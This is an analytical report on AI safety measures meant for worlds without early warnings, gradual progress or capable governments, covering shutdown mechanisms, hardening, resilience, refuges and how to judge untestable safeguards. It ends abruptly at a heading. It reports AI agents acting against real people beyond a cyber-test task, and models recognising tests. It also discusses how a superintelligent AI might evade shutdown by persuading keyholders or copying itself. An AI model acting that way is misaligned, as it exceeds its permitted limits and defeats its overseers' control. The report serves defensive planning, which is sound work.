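# AI safety measures designed for worlds without warnings, continuity or working governments

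## What these bets are and the worlds they are meant for

AI safety is the work of preventing AI from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways its developers did not intend. Most of this work relies on three expectations: that dangerous systems will show warning signs before they do great damage, that AI will improve gradually enough for people to learn from each system before the next arrives, and that governments will be able to act when companies cannot or will not. A smaller body of work is meant for worlds where at least one of these expectations is wrong.

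A tail scenario is a course of events that people judge unlikely but very damaging. It is named after the thin ends, or tails, of a probability curve. This report covers tail scenarios in which warnings, gradual progress or working governments are missing. A tail bet is a measure that helps mainly or only if a tail scenario happens.

### What most safety plans rely on

Google DeepMind's plan against misuse depends heavily on warnings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company gives its models tasks that stand in for dangerous abilities, and decides beforehand what score would indicate that serious misuse is possible. A model that stays below the score needs no special protection. If a model reaches it, the company brings in tighter security, monitoring and limits on who may use the model. This works only if a model reaches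 the score in testing before the harm occurs. Such plans are common. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing risk as their models grow more capable.

Shah and colleagues are also unusually open about relying on gradual progress. They assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability will not jump while the inputs to it, such as computing power and research effort, grow gradually. They think some major unforeseen problem would be very likely if AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete. Continuity lets them test their methods on each generation of models, correct mistakes, and plan for the next few increases in scale while leaving far more capable systems for later.

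The clearest example of dependence on governments is *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Barnett and Scher want countries to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping dangerous AI development on demand. They hope it will lead to a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium lasting until researchers could justify resuming development. Countries could build the machinery early, but someone with authority would still have to decide to use it, and rival states would have to comply.

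There are decent reasons to plan in these ways. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Warnings and gradual progress ease the dilemma because they let evidence build up while there is still time to use it. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, and say that some approaches that could offer stronger theoretical guarantees may not be ready in time.

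### Three conditions that can fail separately

Warnings are missing when no sign of danger reaches people early enough for them to respond. The sign might be a test result or a warning shot, which is a harmful or alarming AI event that comes before a catastrophe and leaves time to act. Tests may not provide this warning. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that models more often distinguish test settings from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, finds in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people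 oversee AI systems are weakening. These findings are about the tools for detecting danger and do not show that a catastrophe would come without warning.

A different failure occurs when the people who could respond to a warning ignore it, and better tests would not fix that. Sometimes people do respond. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had acted against real people during one of its cyber tests, well beyond what the task called for. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and monitoring, and resumed most testing by 1 October. But AISI only had to stop its own work, which is much easier than stopping someone else's.

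A discontinuity is a jump in capability so abrupt that experience with earlier systems is little help in predicting the next one. People often confuse this with fast progress. Shah and colleagues assume there will be no large leap in capability without a comparable leap in the inputs. Their assumption sets no limit on progress per year, and they accept that progress might become very fast, because AI could speed up the research that produces better AI.

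Smooth progress can also end badly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets this out with a simple model. Let C_AI(t) stand for the capability of AI at time t, and C_control(t) for people's capability to control it, on the same fixed scale. The gap between them is

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

The gap between C_AI and C_control widens whenever C_AI grows faster, even without a sudden jump. According to the paper, this proves little, because a widening gap may still be small or never cross a boundary that matters for safety, and AI may improve defences too. Still, under this model, a measure that only guards against sudden jumps would miss a large part of the problem.

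Abrupt change can also be confined to one field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that new AI abilities abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. General capability did not jump by nearly that much, but this may have made little practical difference to the people who had to repair the software.

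A world lacks working governments when no state is both able and willing to act in time. A state may have collapsed, deliberately stayed out of AI, or be capable but unable to get its rivals to cooperate. Barnett and Scher sort possible futures by what governments do. Besides the "Off Switch and Halt" world, they describe three others. In the "Light-Touch" world, states leave companies mostly alone. In the "Threat of Sabotage" world, states hold back each other's AI projects. In the "US National Project" world, Washington races to build advanced AI and to control its development everywhere. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in this last world, where the government is strong but could still face a jump in AI capabilities it did not foresee.

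At the end of 2026, governments have some power to act but use it unevenly. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, notes that government directives led to the withdrawal of earlier Fable and Mythos models made by the AI company Anthropic. A worldwide halt would require much more than getting one company's models withdrawn. In Britain, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that progress has outpaced several of the practices people use to manage risk, and adds that the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

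### Loss of control

Most of these measures address loss of control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems, which can do many kinds of task, operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". For this to happen, the systems would need enough ability to undermine human control and a tendency to do so, and people would have to deploy them with the access and opportunity to do harm.

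The two halves of "extremely costly or impossible" call for different preparations, and Gruetzemacher (2026) bases the scheme in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* on this difference. If regaining control is extremely costly, people need a plan to contain the system, remove the threat and then recover. In the most extreme cases, that plan includes shutting down power and production and accepting catastrophic side effects. If regaining control is impossible, no response plan helps, so people can only act beforehand. Gruetzemacher hopes early investment can move scenarios from "impossible" to "extremely costly". An impossible case need not mean extinction, since people might survive with no say in their future and no way to regain it.

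Definitions of loss of control differ in some details. Bengio, Clare and colleagues focus on AI systems that actively undermine control, and treat separately the passive case, in which people gradually lose control by relying too heavily on AI. Gruetzemacher borrows their definition but counts long over-dependence as a form of "accidental" loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) fairly criticizes much of the literature for never defining control. The disagreement matters in practice because a device that cuts off a rogue system in seconds does not help a society that has forgotten how to run its power grid without AI.

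Researchers also disagree about whether loss of control is unlikely. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds such scenarios only weakly plausible, though it supports continued monitoring. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default result if companies soon build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in every strategically relevant activity. People who share their view would not consider preparing for loss of control a bet on an unlikely outcome.

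### AI at the end of 2026

The International AI Safety Report covers evidence from before December 2025. At that time, AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, and the report judged that systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. That picture is out of date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a model that solved two open problems in black hole physics and, in 30 hours, put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. METR (2026) found a substantial improvement in Mythos 5.2 on tasks with verifiable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

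AI models' judgement lags behind their technical skill. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. A July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face showed that developers can't guarantee their models' good behaviour either. The technical skill that loss-of-control scenarios require is no longer far-fetched, but the sustained judgement needed for a long campaign against human opposition is harder to find in today's systems and harder to test for.

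### Four families of measures

Agent foundations is mathematical research on what goal-directed reasoning systems are and how they behave, whatever technology they are built with. It is appealing in a world where AI capabilities jump suddenly because a theorem that covers a class of systems applies to the first very powerful one as well as the weak ones, and people can apply it without first seeing a near-disaster. However, the work may take too long, and a finished theory would protect nobody if developers ignored it.

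Emergency mechanisms agreed in advance are a form of pre-commitment. People settle the response before a crisis so that it does not depend on a new decision during the crisis. Some mechanisms are automatic. A circuit breaker interrupts a process when a set condition is met and allows a quick reset, as when a stock exchange halts trading after a steep fall. A fail-closed system stops when it loses permission, power or contact. Other mechanisms, including the Off Switch, still need someone to give the order. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidental loss of control, because breaking the connections ends the problem, and a planned series of authorised, escalating steps against an AI system that adapts and fights back.

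Hardening a system means making it harder to attack, even for a very capable attacker. Gruetzemacher argues that defenders don't have to outwit a superintelligence if their defences rest on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get round. His examples include hardware that will not run an autonomous machine without a valid cryptographic authorisation, and energy systems with a physical shutdown that only people can operate. He draws on work by Vermeer and Heitzenrater at the research organisation RAND, who want to push a superintelligent attacker towards riskier methods such as persuading people, so the people who hold the keys remain a weak point.

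Societal resilience is the ability of a society to keep essential functions going, or restore them, after a shock. Food, medicine and backup power rank high on Gruetzemacher's list, partly because leaders will more readily order a drastic shutdown if they know that people can live through it. The Singapore Consensus made resilience a separate pillar of its research agenda in 2026 because efforts at prevention had proved insufficient. A refuge is a place designed to keep a group alive through a global catastrophe and to help recovery afterwards. It requires little from people outside, but it works only if the catastrophe spares it and its occupants eventually have a world they can return to.

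The table lists these measures against the three missing conditions. It splits two families because automatic and authorised shutdowns have different weaknesses, as do refuges and broader resilience. The entries are judgements based on how each measure would work.

| Measure | If warnings are missing | If progress jumps | If governments cannot act | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
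| Agent foundations | Holds, if the theory is ready | Holds; this is its main purpose | Partly; developers can use it, but nobody can make them | Time, and a theory that fits real systems |
| Circuit breakers and fail-closed designs | Partly; they need a trigger during the event, though no earlier sign | Partly; a far more capable system may avoid the trigger | Holds once installed | A good trigger, and operators who leave the device switched on |
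| Off Switch and authorised escalation | Weak; someone must see a reason to act | Partly, if the order comes in time | Fails | Political will and international cooperation |
| Hardened infrastructure | Holds | Holds where the limits are truly physical or mathematical | Partly; owners can act alone, but gaps remain | Work done beforehand, and trustworthy keyholders |
| Societal resilience | Holds for general preparations | Holds if the damage is survivable | Partly; local supplies can last for a while | Stocks, skills and local organisation |
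| Refuges | Holds if occupied in time | Holds if the danger does not reach them | Holds for a time | A liveable world afterwards |

### Which of them are true tail bets

As a rough test, a measure is a true tail bet if nobody would pay for it in a world where warnings come, progress stays gradual and governments cope. In that world, hospitals would still want backup power, and software companies would still want fewer vulnerabilities, given the amount of AI-assisted hacking already under way. Circuit breakers would clearly be worth having too, since exchanges, nuclear plants and electricity grids use such devices against ordinary failures, and Gruetzemacher thinks versions for AI could go into service now with little political difficulty.

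Refuges come closest to a pure tail bet. In a world that goes well, a sealed shelter stocked for years is mostly an expense. As a safety measure, agent foundations is nearly as dependent on the tail. Some of its mathematics may be interesting or useful anyway, but the case for hurrying depends on a world in which people get no practice. The Off Switch is only partly a tail bet. Barnett and Scher argue that being able to monitor AI development and enforce limits on it would also help against terrorism and geopolitical instability, so part of the system would be useful in ordinary times. They also list slower benefits from AI among the drawbacks of a Halt, and people would face that delay whether or not the danger was real.

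Some hardening and resilience measures are also pure tail bets. Patching a water company's computers is useful this year, but redesigning them to withstand a superintelligence may cost far more and prevent nothing that patching wouldn't. The extra spending needs its own justification, usually an expected-value argument that weights the size of the benefit by the chance that the scenario happens. People also learn about the cheaper measures from everyday use. Storms test backup generators and criminals test network defences, while a refuge for the end of civilisation may stand for decades without a comparable test.

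## How to judge a measure that cannot be tried before it is needed

Fully testing a refuge would require a global catastrophe, and fully testing a plan to shut down a superintelligent AI would require a superintelligent AI that resists. If either measure fails, there may be nobody able to repair it and try again.

Years without a catastrophe provide little evidence that a measure works. A refuge may have lost no occupants only because it has never had any. Supporters of a measure therefore have to rely on partial evidence, and each kind leaves something different unknown.

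### Substitutes for a full trial

Proof covers the most cases, because the conclusion of a correct proof holds wherever its assumptions are met, even in cases nobody has tried. But an engineer might prove that a chip's control program always halts the chip within a second of losing a valid permission signal, and still not know whether a contractor has wired a way around the chip. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the forerunner of the 2026 research agenda, uses the engineering terms verification and validation for this distinction. A proof can settle verification, which means justifying the belief that a system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?"). Validation takes knowledge of the world, because it means making sure that the specification and the system meet people's needs ("did I build the right system?").

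Component tests provide some of that knowledge. A technician can open a relay ten thousand times and count the failures to estimate its failure rate. Such tests reveal much less about how the parts behave together. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) applies to AI an argument that Charles Perrow made about nuclear plants and other complex technology. When a system has many interacting parts and little slack, small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw, so some accidents will happen however good the individual safety devices are.

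In an adversarial test, skilled attackers try to defeat the measure, sometimes on a cyber range (a simulated network where they can do no real damage). A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one shows only that these attackers did not find a way in with the time and money they had. Reporting how much effort an attack took is more informative than reporting only whether it succeeded. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The testers could still find some way past every system's safeguards. Several hours of work may deter a casual criminal, but probably not an attacker that never gets tired.

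Exercises, such as those RAND has run on AI crises, test the people who would have to act. They are good at revealing missing phone numbers and officials who each thought someone else had the authority to act. They are less reliable for measuring willingness to order a drastic shutdown, which organisers would most like to measure, because participants know that nobody will lose power, money or a job over their decisions.

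A simulation can run an event thousands of times, including versions too dangerous to stage. Its results depend on the equations and numbers the modellers chose, so a simulation of food supplies after a power failure is of little use if the modellers guessed wrong about how long drivers will keep turning up for work. Modellers can at least vary each guess to see which ones change the results, and therefore which quantities are worth measuring.

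Past famines, blackouts and wars involved real fear and real stakes, which exercises and simulations lack. There are few such cases, though, and people tend to remember the ones that left survivors to write about them. None involved an opponent more capable than every human being.

People use expert judgement because it is available for any question, but it needs scrutiny for the same reason. Weather forecasters become good at estimating chances because they find out the next day whether they were right, and nobody has had that kind of feedback on loss of control. Experts can still help a great deal by pointing out something a measure depends on that everyone else missed, and somebody has to judge whether a historical case or a simulation is close enough to count as evidence.

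### What a clean record can show

Drills and component tests have one big advantage, which is that people can count the results. Suppose that a shutdown procedure fails with probability p each time, and that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

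(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n once n reaches a few dozen.

| Trials in a row without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

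Thirty clean drills sound like a good record. An organisation that held one a month would need two and a half years to build it, and the procedure might still fail nearly one time in ten. To bring the bound below one in a thousand, the organisation would need 2,995 clean drills, or about 250 years of them. (The bound is not an estimate. The true rate may be far lower, and people may have other good reasons to think so, but the clean record alone does not establish it.)

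The calculation also takes for granted that the real event will be like the drills. Let q be the chance that it differs in some way that matters, and f the chance that the procedure fails if it does. The overall chance of failure is then

(1 − q)p + qf.

If q is 30% and f is 50%, numbers invented for illustration, the procedure fails 15% of the time in the real event even if it never fails under drill conditions. If p is at the 9.5% bound, the overall failure rate is about 22%. More drills of the same kind only reduce uncertainty about p. It would be better to make the next drill as different from the others as possible, for example by holding it at night or with half the staff missing, although the simple formula fits varied drills less well.

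Independence can fail as well. Thirty drills with the same crew, equipment and script may contain little more information than three or four.

A measure is harder to judge when an adversary can choose the moment to attack. A cut-off switch might work except during a weekly maintenance window of 100 minutes, about 1% of the week. Drills at random times would find it working 99 times in 100, and a series of thirty would have a 74% chance of missing the fault. An attacker who knew about the window would strike then, and the switch would fail every time. An AI system may also behave differently in a real emergency than in a test. AISI reported in December 2026 that recent models often suspect they are being tested, which weakens tests that rely on observing their behaviour.

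### When safeguards fail together

A common answer to these doubts is to use several safeguards, an approach known as defence in depth. Song and colleagues organise their research agenda around it, with work on building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening after release. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and they fail independently, all three fail together only one time in a thousand.

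Common-cause failure is when a single cause makes several safeguards fail together. Suppose a data centre has three ways to stop a dangerous AI system: a software command, a remote power switch, and a guard who can pull a breaker. The command and the switch both run over the company's network, and the guard waits for an order sent over it. In 5% of emergencies, an attacker has already taken the network down, so all three fail.

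Each safeguard can still have an overall failure rate of exactly one in ten. Let c be the chance of the common cause, and x the chance that a given safeguard fails for reasons of its own when the common cause is absent. Then

c + (1 − c)x = 0.10, and the chance that all three fail is c + (1 − c)x³.

If c is 5%, x is about 5.3%, and all three safeguards fail together 5.01% of the time, fifty times the one-in-a-thousand figure. A common cause that occurs only 1% of the time still raises the joint failure rate to about 1.1%, eleven times that figure.

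Adding a fourth safeguard on the same network barely helps, since the joint failure rate stays at 5.0%. Giving the guard standing permission to pull the breaker whenever the network goes down would help much more. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the problem, because each would show the expected failure rate of one in ten. Joint drills could reveal it if they reproduced the attack on the network, but even then there is about a 21% chance that all three safeguards would never fail together in thirty drills.

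Different pieces of evidence for a measure can depend on the same assumption. For example, a proof, a simulation and an exercise may all seem to support a shutdown plan when all three assume that the AI system has no copy running elsewhere. If that assumption is wrong, none of them supports the plan.

### A preparedness score and COVID-19

A hindcast checks a method against events that have already happened. Pandemic preparedness allows an unusually good hindcast, because experts scored nearly every country shortly before the coronavirus pandemic. The Global Health Security (GHS) Index appeared in October 2019. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a project of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. A panel of 21 experts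 from 13 countries developed the framework, which scored 195 countries out of 100 on preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks, and on their health systems, compliance with international norms, and wider political and social risks. The United States came first with 83.5, and the average was about 40.

The index did badly in early comparisons with countries' results. Abbey and colleagues ranked 36 wealthy countries on cases, deaths, recoveries and testing as of 15 May 2020. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, the top three countries on the index, came 32nd, 35th and last. New Zealand, joint 35th on the index worldwide, came first. Overall, countries that scored higher on the index tended to do worse, with a moderate correlation of 0.41. The data were rough, though, and gave New Zealand a recovery rate of 124%.

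Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, studied how quickly countries found their first COVID-19 case and how many people died. Up to 20 February 2020, the risk of infected passengers arriving by air from China explained most of the variation in timing, and the GHS score added very little. The score did not predict deaths per million by 1 July either, but the share of the population aged 65 or over did. Each extra percentage point was associated with a death rate about 10% higher.

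That finding pointed to a flaw in the comparison. Countries with high scores tend to be rich, and rich countries tend to have old populations, whom COVID-19 was far more likely to kill. They also count their dead more thoroughly. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attribute the puzzle largely to oversimplified analysis and misclassified deaths, together with older populations and earlier outbreaks. Timing alone could reverse the result. In the larger EU countries and the UK, Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a correlation between scores and death rates of +0.52 early in the pandemic, none by the end of 2020, and −0.55 by July 2021. (A negative figure means that better-prepared countries had fewer deaths.)

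The most thorough attempt to correct for age and under-reporting is by Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They took estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in normal times, for 183 countries in 2020 and 2021. They then divided each country's figure by the number of COVID-19 deaths it would have had if each of its age groups had died at the American rate:

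comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (US death rate in age group i × country's population in age group i).

Before this adjustment, the correlation between GHS scores and excess mortality was +0.11, which could easily be due to chance. Afterwards it was −0.39. With national income held constant, each additional five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a world average of 1.79. Ledesma and colleagues mainly used the 2021 edition of the index, which came out during the pandemic, and a hindcast is much weaker evidence if the forecasters could already see the outcome. However, the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

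*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) reports a similar reversal. At 300 days after a country's first case, higher scores on the index were associated with slightly higher reported death rates. After corrections for missing deaths and for age, each 10% increase in score was associated with a death rate about 10% lower, though this was borderline statistically significant.

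The favourable result also has weaknesses. When Ledesma and colleagues replaced excess-death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) with estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the link between scores and mortality disappeared. They note that the two alternatives rely more heavily on reported deaths. Where records are poor, IHME has to model deaths partly from other characteristics of each country, so the modelling may account for some of the association. Some of the researchers also had an interest in the result. According to a GHS Index web page about the study, they worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which co-produces the index.

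Studies that use the IHME figures do not always find a benefit from preparedness either. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) used them for 177 countries, but studied infections and the share of infected people who died as separate outcomes. After adjusting for age, income, body weight, smoking and several other factors, it found no meaningful association between preparedness indices and either outcome. Trust in government, trust between people and low corruption were all more clearly linked to lower infection rates.

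Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, used actual monthly death records, which limited them to 59 mostly richer countries. Countries with higher index scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the association was weaker and in most years not statistically significant. They conclude that the index mainly reflects a country's broader capacity, including its wealth and institutions.

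Together, the studies give little reason to think that preparing did harm, although the first comparisons seemed to suggest it. There is moderate evidence that countries with high scores lost fewer people than their age structure would imply, but rather weak evidence that the score adds much to knowing that a country is rich and well governed. The United States fits this reading. It led the index but came only 41st of 57 high-income countries on age-adjusted mortality in the analysis by Ledesma and colleagues, who blame a fragmented response.

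Among the individual indicators, government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with mortality, while exercising response plans had a correlation of only −0.12, which was not statistically significant. The weak correlation is a reason not to treat the existence of a drill programme as evidence that a country is ready. It does not show that exercises are useless, since the index relied on public information and could hardly measure how good an exercise was.

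Researchers could test the index against a real pandemic, using years of data from nearly two hundred countries, and they still disagree about how useful it was. Anyone assessing measures against loss of control will have much less evidence.

### Five criteria

Readers can use the following criteria to compare measures without a full trial. The criteria do not produce a score, and the GHS Index gives some reason for caution about adding unlike things together.

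1. Stated dependences. The people proposing a measure should list what has to hold for it to work, including electricity, communications, legal authority and the cooperation of particular people. They should also mark anything that other safeguards rely on, because that is where to look for common-cause failure.

2. Testable parts. It should be clear which parts people can test now, under what conditions and how many times, and which part no test can reach. A refuge's air filters and food stores are easy to test, and volunteers could spend a year inside. Whether a hostile AI would leave the place alone is another matter.

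3. Benefit if the scenario never comes. Jackson argues that resilience to AI accidents would protect profit margins in fairly good futures and could decide whether a country survives in bad ones. A measure like that can be worth having even if the evidence about the worst case stays poor, whereas the case for a pure tail bet rests on the worst case alone.

4. Possible harm. Safety measures can cause damage through false alarms, misuse or misplaced confidence. Suppose an automatic cut-off trips by mistake once in 10,000 hours, and the emergency it guards against comes once a century. It will then shut things down wrongly about 88 times for each real emergency. This may be tolerable if the cut-off stops one research computer, but not if it stops a hospital's power supply.

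5. What finding would justify abandoning the bet. Supporters should name this in advance, along with the data they will use. Someone who had promised in 2019 to judge the GHS Index by reported deaths in mid-2020 would have thrown it out, while someone who had chosen IHME's age-adjusted excess deaths would have kept it. With no promise either way, people could wait and pick the figures they liked. For a shutdown plan, the finding might be a series of realistic drills in which officials with a clear alarm in front of them always take longer to agree than an AI system would need to copy itself elsewhere.

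## Expected-value arguments for and against preparing for unlikely worlds

A funder with a limited budget has to choose between measures that help in likely worlds and measures that help only in unlikely ones. The usual way to compare them is by expected value, which weights what a measure would achieve in each scenario by the chance of that scenario:

value of a measure = Σ P(s) × Δ(s) × V(s).

The sum runs over all scenarios s. P(s) is the probability of a scenario, Δ(s) is how much the measure raises the chance of a good outcome if that scenario happens, and V(s) is how much better the good outcome is than the bad one. The product Δ(s) × V(s) is the measure's leverage, or how much a given effort changes the outcome if the scenario happens.

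Suppose that two projects cost the same and that the value at stake is 1 everywhere. The numbers are invented.

| Project | Probability of the world where it helps | Gain in the chance of a good outcome | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety work | 0.90 | 0.2 percentage points | 0.0018 |
| Tail bet | 0.05 | 3 percentage points | 0.0015 |
| Same tail bet, with two further conditions, each half likely | 0.0125 | 3 percentage points | 0.000375 |

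The tail bet has fifteen times the leverage of the ordinary work, which almost makes up for the low probability of its world. It would match the ordinary work's expected value if that probability were 6%, or if the gain were 3.6 points. With the two extra conditions, the gain would have to be 14.4 points. Real tail bets often depend on conditions like these. A refuge helps only if people reach it in time and the danger leaves it intact, and an unfinished mathematical theory may help only if later AI researchers can complete it.

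Supporters of preparing for unlikely worlds sometimes appeal to the size of the stakes, since a catastrophe could prevent all future generations from existing. That is a reason to spend money on safety rather than on something trivial, but it doesn't help to choose between two safety projects that protect the same future, because the value of that future is the same for both.

### The case for tail bets

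The best argument for preparing for unlikely worlds is that few people work on it. When hundreds of researchers already study how to test gradually improving models, one more will probably find little that the others would have missed, but the tenth person to think seriously about a sudden jump in capability may find a great deal. Neglect only suggests that more work would be useful, though, because people may have left a problem alone after finding nothing useful to do about it.

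Commercial incentives strengthen the argument for preparing for unlikely worlds. An AI company whose model deletes a customer's files loses sales and risks lawsuits, so it has a commercial reason to pay for ordinary safety work. In a simple economic model, it keeps spending until the next dollar would earn more elsewhere. If a charity then funds the same kind of work, the company can cut back, and the charity may have added almost nothing. Customers don't pay extra for protection against a disaster that neither they nor the company would survive, so a charity that funds such protection doesn't displace company spending. Real companies don't set their budgets this precisely, and an outside group may do the same work more honestly, but the model is still a reason to consider what companies would have paid for anyway.

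A portfolio of seemingly different projects can also be vulnerable to common-cause failure. A new test for dangerous abilities, a tool for monitoring AI agents and a law on reporting incidents all assume that danger will be noticeable before it is too late.

### When it makes sense to diversify

Investors spread money over many shares to reduce variance, the amount by which the result may differ from its average. Plain expected value gives no reason to reduce variance in the chance of survival. Suppose one programme is certain to raise that chance by one percentage point, while another has an even chance of raising it by two points or not at all. The overall chance of survival is the same with either, so their expected value is equal. Someone who wants to avoid the worst case for its own sake can still prefer the first programme, but expected value does not include that preference.

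Diminishing returns do justify diversifying. If every dollar did as much good as the one before, the funder in the example should give everything to ordinary work, because 0.0018 is more than 0.0015. Suppose instead that a project's benefit grows with the square root of its share of the budget, so that the first dollars do the most good. Let x be the share that goes to ordinary work. The total value is then

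0.0018√x + 0.0015√(1 − x),

which is highest when x is about 59%. The tail bet gets the other 41%, and the total is about 0.0023, or 30% more than ordinary work could achieve with the whole budget. With the two extra conditions, the best share for the tail bet falls to about 4%, and including it raises the total by only 2%.

A funder can reasonably support a project that would help only in an unlikely world without thinking it is the best project available. How much to give depends heavily on how likely that world is and on how quickly ordinary work benefits less from additional funding, and nobody has measured either very well.

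### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

If a measure depends on five conditions that each seem likely, at 70%, all five will hold only about 17% of the time if they are independent. Supporters of a measure tend to mention its conditions one at a time, so listeners may never see the combined probability.

A measure can also do harm in worlds it wasn't meant for, and that harm counts in the formula, which sums over all scenarios, including the likely one. If the tail bet in the example lowered the chance of a good outcome in the ordinary world by 0.17 percentage points, perhaps by drawing skilled people away from urgent work, that would cancel its entire value.

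It is legitimate to concentrate on worlds where one's work makes a difference, because leverage measures that difference, but the calculation must also include how probable those worlds are. Otherwise, people may be tempted to choose a world that suits their skills. A mathematician may reason that other people will solve the problem if AI improves gradually, so the only world worth planning for is one where AI improves suddenly and developers want mathematical results. Each step sounds practical, but the conclusion favors the mathematician's own skills. A former diplomat could use the same method to choose a world that needs treaties.

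All of these errors are hard to correct because feedback is weak. Someone who overestimates the chance of a world without warnings, for example, may never find out that they were wrong.

### Whether short timelines deserve more attention

The debate over AI timelines shows how much expected-value arguments depend on factors that people leave out. Many people in AI safety argue for concentrating on worlds where very powerful AI arrives soon ("short timelines"), because fewer people are ready for such worlds and the risk of AI takeover is higher in them. These worlds overlap with the tail scenarios in this report, since progress would probably be faster and governments would have less time to react. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, challenges the argument by comparing worlds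 in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

Longer timelines allow safety researchers to build up money, staff and knowledge. The note puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, at 10 to 25% a year. But governments and other institutions would also have longer to notice the danger, which would leave fewer excellent opportunities for anyone else.

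V, the value at stake, is the less familiar part of the argument. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the surviving world is likely to go well. Two contributors to the note estimated this by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it.

| Chance, if AI does not take over, of | 2027, contributor A | 2035, contributor A | 2027, contributor B | 2035, contributor B |
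|---|---|---|---|---|
| avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| avoiding other global catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| people with good enough values having power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

The two contributors' estimates of how well the future would go differ by a factor of four or five, but they roughly agree on how the two dates compare. One values the future 1.29 times as highly in the 2035 world as in the 2027 world, and the other 1.54 times. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world is therefore worth about as much as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

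Forethought concludes that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well clear that bar and should focus on short timelines. Funders probably can't clear it, because new projects could not usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars in so little time, so worlds closer to 2035 look like a better focus for them.

The contributors admit that the numbers are fragile and that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the most valuable futures on short timelines. The note also does not estimate how likely each date is, so anyone using it has to supply that probability, P(s).

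### Four ways to survive

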